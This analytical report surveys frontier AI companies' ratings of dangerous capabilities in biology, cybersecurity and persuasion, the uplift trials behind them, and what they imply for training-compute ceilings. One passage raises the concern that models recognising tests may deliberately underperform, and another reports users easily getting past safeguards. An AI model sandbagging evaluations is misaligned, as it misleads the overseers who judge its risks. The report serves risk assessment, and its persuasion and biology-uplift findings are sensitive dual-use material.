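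Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5, from earlier that year, had CB-1 capability but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for previous models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help found that it reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced new ideas. It built on weak questions instead of challenging them, gave overly optimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented earlier research, and stated guesses as firm figures. Catching these mistakes took expertise, so the model could not replace an expert.

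Anthropic also judges the newest version, which it presented on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), to be below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but still poor at telling which ideas are new and which technical details matter. He agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic has never explained what result would have changed it.

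Although Anthropic did not declare CB-2, it restricted access to more kinds of dual-use biology research on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. The company evidently saw enough danger to tighten its safeguards.

Cybersecurity is harder to compare across the two companies. Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from the evaluations required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. It describes Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet for cyber tasks. Its summary compares scores but doesn't name a threshold that the model has crossed, so a reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether OpenAI would have called the model Critical.

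### The first precautionary ratings

The earliest of these declarations came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards against misuse and theft that it had never before applied to a model. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the level of help with weapons that called for ASL-3. The threshold at the time covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its wording was close to that of today's CB-1.

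Three months later, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry. It called the decision precautionary, stating in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions make sense as safety policy. If a company waits for proof that its model helps amateurs build weapons, that proof may be a disaster, whereas unnecessary safeguards do comparatively little harm. For estimating D, however, a precautionary rating is much weaker evidence than a positive finding. It means that the company's tests could no longer show the model to be harmless, which can happen because the model is dangerous or because the tests have become too easy.

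### Persuasion

The companies disagree about whether safety frameworks should cover mass persuasion. In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, which meant roughly that the model's writing was as persuasive as typical human writing. Two months later, the company revised its framework and dropped the category.

OpenAI said it would now track only capabilities whose risks were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It would handle persuasion separately, through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Persuasion probably has the most difficulty meeting the last criterion, since propaganda tends to work slowly and a society can sometimes correct its effects. OpenAI's current ratings leave out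 persuasion, so they don't show that its models lack this ability.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold (Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels") covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and plausibly cause severe harm. Google said it added the threshold to put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels, including the one for manipulation. The model had passed an alert threshold for cybersecurity, which Google sets lower to get early warning. These results came almost a year before OpenAI's first Critical rating and are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

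Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets legal obligations such as those under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, has two tiers for manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure work of an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from beginning to end with less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

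Anthropic tested for Tier 2 by having Mythos 5.1 run campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, which banned accounts and limited posting much as real ones do. It used a version of the model with reduced safety training because the normal version refused the task. One campaign aimed to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other aimed to inflame divisions within a country. At the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. The median scores for Mythos 5 were 24 and 23.5.

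Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the people the model was supposed to persuade, so nobody knows whether real people would have come to trust the model or kept their changed beliefs. These objections are fair, but the test is still evidence that the model can do the organizational work of an influence campaign nearly alone, which used to be a large part of the cost.

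### The ratings and training compute

The table lists the companies' main judgments alongside each model's training compute. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, and the column is blank where no credible estimate exists.

| Capability | Company | Model | Date | Judgment | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Critical | |
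| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High | |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Below CB-2 | |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1, below CB-2 | |
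| Manipulation | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Tier 2 inconclusive | |
| Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Treated as High | |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | CB-1, below CB-2 | |
| Manipulation | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below critical level | |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as High | about 5 × 10²⁵ (uncertain) |
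| Weapons, including biological | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 level not ruled out | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
| Persuasion | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (low precision) |

Companies have made their firmest declarations of danger about models whose compute is unknown to outsiders. For GPT-6 Astra, the disclosed hardware could have performed around 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, so D for Critical cyber ability is probably no higher than a few times 10²⁷ FLOP and could be far lower.

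The models with usable estimates of training compute have less certain risk ratings. OpenAI, for example, described its rating of GPT-5 as a precaution. If GPT-5 did give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, then about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP was enough in 2025. A run of that size falls below California's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a ban on runs above that threshold would have allowed it. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have prevented it, but with methods improving threefold a year, a run at the ceiling would match its capabilities in about three and a half years.

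### What a rating can establish

Anthropic's judgments on CB-1 are still somewhat precautionary, but a reader of only the Mythos 5.1 card's summary would miss this. In the summary, the company writes that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed discussion, it says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did.

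Judgments that a model falls short of a threshold have the opposite weakness. No company can ethically test whether its model enables people to build and release a new pathogen, so it tests parts of the process instead. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 would take evidence about nearly the whole process, but a company can conclude that it has not by finding one part that is missing or uncertain. Mythos 5.1 beat the benchmark in one of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2, which has models predict properties of new virus shells, but Anthropic regards such tests as necessary and not sufficient. Anthropic may well be right about the model. But if any remaining weakness is enough to conclude that a model is below the threshold, companies will tend to keep reaching that conclusion until very late.

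Models may also perform below their ability in tests. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 whose safeguards the company had removed, and even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worries that a model might deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test, although he has no direct evidence that Astra did so in biology.

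Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence for Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. Among other concerns, they noted that the verdict depends heavily on a few people's opinions. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons, so replacing one could change the panel's overall assessment. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero out of four.

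The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not given the model enough inference compute. In one test, on designing RNA sequences, the model had two hours, one graphics chip and a million tokens, worth about $50. The competing human experts had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that the experts' time and tools amounted to two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic show how the score changes as the model gets more compute. That would also help with the question of compute ceilings, since a limit on training compute doesn't stop users from using more compute for inference.

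### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI and Anthropic write the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results, and they earn money from the models that pass. This gives them a reason to rate models low, since a high rating brings expensive safeguards and sometimes delays. Their declarations that a model is dangerous therefore deserve more trust than their reassurances. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra goes against this incentive, though it also advertises how capable the model is. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with acknowledging that Astra had reached High for self-improvement when the company could have avoided the issue.

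Outsiders have had more access in some areas than in others. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automated AI research in a February report, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the text. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. For biology, outside organizations helped design and grade some of the tests, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable independent judgment on whether the model had crossed the threshold. The reviewers of the CB-2 verdict found this highly concerning. They wanted a third party to see the unpublished data, question the company and publish its own conclusion.

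Without such access, outsiders can mostly judge only the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is and does not evaluate the models themselves.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse in the automatic filters it uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company introduced the filters with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but for the next eleven months they did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse does not make the ratings wrong, but it shows that even a cautious rating does not guarantee that the safeguards attached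 to it are working everywhere, and that outsiders can miss such failures.

The ratings also leave out much of what companies have built. In its August risk report, Anthropic discussed two internal models that it has no plans to release. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first external deployment at High for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. If a company reaches a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, the public ratings will date that capability later than it actually appeared.

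### Changing thresholds and earlier warnings

Companies revise their thresholds as well as their ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to two thresholds since the previous edition, those for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because the companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how the models would turn out. But ratings from different years are then no longer on the same scale, so a model rated below a threshold in 2025 may have been held to a different standard from one rated below it in 2026.

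Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, so its measure includes help from improvements in ordinary software since then. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 has no baseline year, so two companies could agree on every test result for the same model and still rate it differently.

One proposal for making the ratings more useful is to keep the present thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. The warning levels would depend on measurable results, such as how much faster people complete part of a task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would announce in advance which result triggers which safeguard. Partial evidence would then count in favor of caution, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

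This would answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would matter, and it would make Anthropic's extra safeguards for Mythos 5 a rule rather than a discretionary step. Choosing the levels would be difficult. A trial in which biologists finish a task in half the time does not show how much more likely an attack has become, so the company would still have to use judgment to set the triggers. But it would have to do so before it saw the results and had a finished model to sell.

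Governments that want a compute ceiling have another reason to ask for such warning levels. Barnett doubted that governments would recognize in time when to lower the ceiling, and current ratings come too late to help. If a smaller model reached a warning level first, governments could have time to act, provided the company reports how much compute the model took.

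## Tests of whether AI helps with dangerous biology

The companies base their biology ratings on three kinds of tests. In a question benchmark, researchers put hard biology questions to a model, or to people working with and without one. In a planning exercise, people write a plan for a demanding laboratory task, and specialists grade it. In a laboratory trial, people do the laboratory work themselves. Tests that more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do take longer and are harder to run, so there are many benchmark scores but few laboratory trials.

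The results depend heavily on the method. By early 2025, the best model beat most expert virologists on written questions. But that summer, novices who could use such models were no more likely to finish a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

### Question benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Each question requires picking out every true statement from a list. Specialists who may consult anything except AI or a colleague score about 22 percent. According to METR, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

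SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest score, about 61 percent with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped develop the benchmark, tested the model in the weeks before its November release. The newer model did worse on two other tests of specialist knowledge, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. The scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they reflect what it knows, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

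The best models now score almost three times as high as experts, so companies can no longer argue that the risk is low because models score below experts.

A newer benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), tests whether models can choose the next experiment in a research project, a skill that exam questions mostly miss. It gave models the records leading up to 20 real research decisions and compared each model's choice with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The laboratory's choice was not necessarily the best one, and each model tried each task only once. Still, the result fits the complaints about poor judgment from the experts who tested Anthropic's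 Mythos models.

The risk of misuse depends more on how much a model adds to what a person can already do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several AI models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

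AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), so going from 5 to 17 percent multiplies the odds by (0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95), or about 3.9.

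On the virology test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, by 49 percent to 25 on one benchmark and 61 percent to 42 on another, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. Safeguards made little difference, as about nine in ten of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

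On one set of virology tasks, novices did no better with AI, scoring 53 percent with it and 58 percent without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's help on the other tasks may have been finding the relevant literature.

These results set an upper bound on D for help with biology on a computer. Claude Opus 4 was trained with an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 11 percent of participants used it, and using it had no significant effect on the results, so the benefit did not depend on that model. OpenAI and Google have not published the training compute of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 10²⁶ FLOP was probably enough by mid-2025, and much less may have been. If 10²⁶ FLOP was needed then, and better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a model trained at MIRI's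 proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could give the same help by about late 2029.

### Planning exercises graded by experts

A planning exercise tests whether someone can assemble knowledge into a workable plan. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefense, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

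Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview wrote protocols that averaged 4.3 critical errors, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six biologists with only the internet produced significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group. The best protocol from any group had two critical errors. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

The size of the advantage over the internet is less clear. One published comparison gives average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without AI. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that part of the system card, gives the control group's average as 0.27. Anthropic's comparison also includes a second control group of eleven people from an earlier trial, which may explain the discrepancy. With groups this small, a few strong or weak participants can change the average considerably. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5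 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times by itself. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as those written by biologists using the model, so the biologists apparently added little on this task.

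In a more open-ended exercise, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found the results consistent with those for earlier models. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model. Their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

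Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a similar verdict that OpenAI received on GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended requests to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

Expert grading is slow and subjective, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that it may become impractical as models improve faster. Grading a written plan also doesn't test the laboratory work, and Anthropic stresses that even a protocol with a perfect score would be hard to carry out.

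The only figure for Claude Mythos's training compute is the forum guess of 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is roughly right for the Preview version, this much compute was enough in early 2026 for a model to help trained biologists make fewer planning errors, but several fatal errors remained. It is still unknown how much compute would be needed for reliably workable plans.

### The Active Site trial

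Only one large trial has had novices do laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Staff gave safety training but no technical guidance. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with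 the safety filters switched off. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the AI group would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

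The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, by 3 to 14 percentage points, and a rate 2 points lower on the fifth. The largest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

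After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 86 percent. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no effect and a reduced chance of success.

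Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could rule out only large effects. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

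### Forecasts of the trial

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

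| | Completed core tasks, internet only | Completed core tasks, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13 percent, below even the superforecasters' forecast of 16 percent. The forecasts of how much AI would multiply the success rate all lie within the trial's interval, so the trial does not contradict them. The virologists, whose forecast success rates were furthest off, implied a ratio close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The trial gives much firmer evidence about how hard these tasks are for novices than about how much AI helps.

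The result led forecasters to lower their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A major outbreak meant one, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They would put the risk at 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. But they predicted that only 7 percent of AI users would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

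The trial provides little evidence about D. Its models included GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, both trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, and GPT-5 was added late in the trial. These models evidently did not make ordinary novices several times more likely to succeed. But better-prepared users might have got more help from the same models, so D for substantial help in the laboratory could still be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

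### Why benchmarks and laboratory results diverge

Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of the same generation, so the age of the models cannot explain why AI helped so much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Age does matter when comparing the 2025 trial with benchmark scores from late 2026.

A common explanation is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work or watching someone else do it. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show people what to do with their hands. But a lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, because researchers had expected it to make cell culture hard, and the success rate there was much higher than they anticipated. Cell culture was also the task on which AI helped most.

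Novices also have trouble asking good questions and recognizing wrong answers. Experts write the benchmark questions, using precise technical terms and including the relevant facts. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But using AI more might not have helped, because heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

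Some of the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, present a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. One of the tasks began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate among people who chose correctly was therefore 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that the original count implies. The people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the laboratory work, so nobody can tell exactly how much the bad advice lowered the success rate.

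Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit, which seems likely, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Even if newer models do help more, the improvement could come from better methods, more training compute or both, so it would not by itself give an estimate of D.

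The trial may have understated or overstated what novices could achieve outside it. Participants could not ask other people for help, and many may have needed longer to learn how to use the models well. But Active Site gave them a working laboratory and all the materials, while an attacker would have to obtain these and also join the tasks into one continuous process, which the trial did not require.

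Laboratory evidence also lags behind the release of new models. METR reports that the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, that it cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still correspond to real ability.

### Skeptics, novices and experts

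Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made the skeptical case before any of these trials. They argued that anyone who says AI increases biological risk needs a sound explanation of how it would and a robust test of that explanation. They reviewed research on language models as sources of information and planning help, and on specialized biological AI tools, and found much of it speculative or weak in method. They concluded that the literature did not show that the AI systems of the time posed an immediate risk.

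The Active Site trial met much of the skeptics' demand for better methods, and its main result supports them. Zhang's study is less favorable to them because it found that AI helps novices much more than the internet does, at least with tasks done on a computer. The models have also changed since 2024, and companies now treat their best ones as having reached the CB-1 or High threshold. But the skeptics are still right that no published test covers the whole process. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) also cautions that benchmark performance does not establish the ability to complete a whole experiment.

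Critics of the novice trials say that novices are the wrong people to test, because someone with training can ask better questions and spot more mistakes, and so should benefit from a better model sooner. Experts may have benefited greatly long before a trial finds a large benefit for novices. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

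The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the means. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include 0.2 on average. Experts would pose the greater total risk only if each were more than about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could well be the case today, because an untrained person's chance of success is close to zero. But if a model raised that chance to even a small fraction of an expert's, novices would pose the greater total risk.

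This calculation leaves out people between novices and specialists, such as those with a biology degree or experience in a neighboring field. They far outnumber specialists and are much more capable than novices. The September review suggests that experts can use AI to fill gaps in adjacent fields, while in their own field they mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview had a similar impression. People with partial training may therefore be the most important group to study. Well-funded groups are also a concern, because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help them.

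By mid-2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts, and none seems to have appeared since. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another more than novices do. Researchers could control for these differences by comparing each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without.

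For now, the closest evidence comes from ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is some evidence against AI greatly helping experts at the bench, but it comes from observing scientists at work, not from a controlled trial.

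A government setting a compute ceiling to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons would have to decide whose D to use. If trained people benefit first, their D is lower than novices', and a ceiling based on novice trials would be too high. Anthropic's planning trial suggests that D for modest help to trained biologists was no higher than about 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2026, if the guess about Mythos is right. Repeating the trial with progressively smaller models would show how much lower it is.

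## Experiments on AI persuasion and model size

Persuasion researchers have given the same task to dozens of models, from tiny ones to the frontier. The biology trials compared people with and without AI, but none systematically varied model size, so the persuasion results give the clearest view of how one worrying ability grows with training compute. Persuasiveness grows slowly, by roughly the same amount each time compute increases tenfold, and developers can get similar gains by other means.

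### Persuasion and training compute

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person to agree with an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final rating between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher on the 100-point scale, not that 10 percent of people changed sides.

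The models' pretraining compute ranged from 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Across all of them, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points of persuasion, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Companies train their models differently after pretraining, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers also gave a set of open models identical chat training. Among these, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods, it was only 0.32 points, and the interval included zero. The compute figures for that last group are also uncertain. The study's figure for GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is based on remarks by industry insiders and is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate.

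An earlier experiment with single messages found a similar pattern. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 short arguments, written by 24 models on 10 American political issues, on 25,982 Americans. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 2.9 points more persuasive. The paper called this sharply diminishing returns, which is consistent with the steady gains in the later study. Both found a straight line when they plotted persuasion against the logarithm of model size, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount of persuasion.

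In the earlier experiment, Qwen1.5-7B, a small Chinese model trained with about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, wrote messages about as persuasive as those written by the best models of early 2024 or by human researchers. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because the smallest ones wrote incoherently or strayed from the topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a detectable effect. They expected static messages to stop getting more persuasive soon, since the best models already wrote coherently every time. Conversation seems to leave more room for improvement. In the later study, talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

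### What a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would remove

Suppose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, left people with a new model of that size instead of one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. At the overall rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase, the loss of persuasive effect would be

1.59 × log₁₀(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) = 1.59 × 2 ≈ 3.2 points

Uncertainty in the rate gives a range of 2.1 to 4.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the effect of a frontier model in 2025 at 10.6 points, so the ceiling would remove about 30 percent of that effect.

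Later training could make up the whole loss. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which are thought to be the same size and to differ only in training after pretraining. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers also trained a reward model, a second AI that predicts which of several possible replies will change a person's opinion most, and had chatbots send the reply it selected. The last column of the table shows how much more training compute would produce each gain, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

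| Change | Gain (points) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160-fold |
| Training compute raised from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.18 | 100-fold |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29-fold |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28-fold |
| Reward model, companies' finished models | 0.63 | 2.5-fold |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 | 1.9-fold |

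Small models benefited a lot from the reward model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, below MIRI's ceiling. According to Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, the reward model raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken about 50 times as much compute. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

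That is a little too strong. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o still scored higher, at 11.8 points, and the reward model that helped the small model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Without a large model to choose its replies, the small one might have gained less. But large models already exist, and fine-tuning one on the study's 56,283 conversations would almost certainly take far less than the 10²³ FLOP of further training that MIRI's draft allows.

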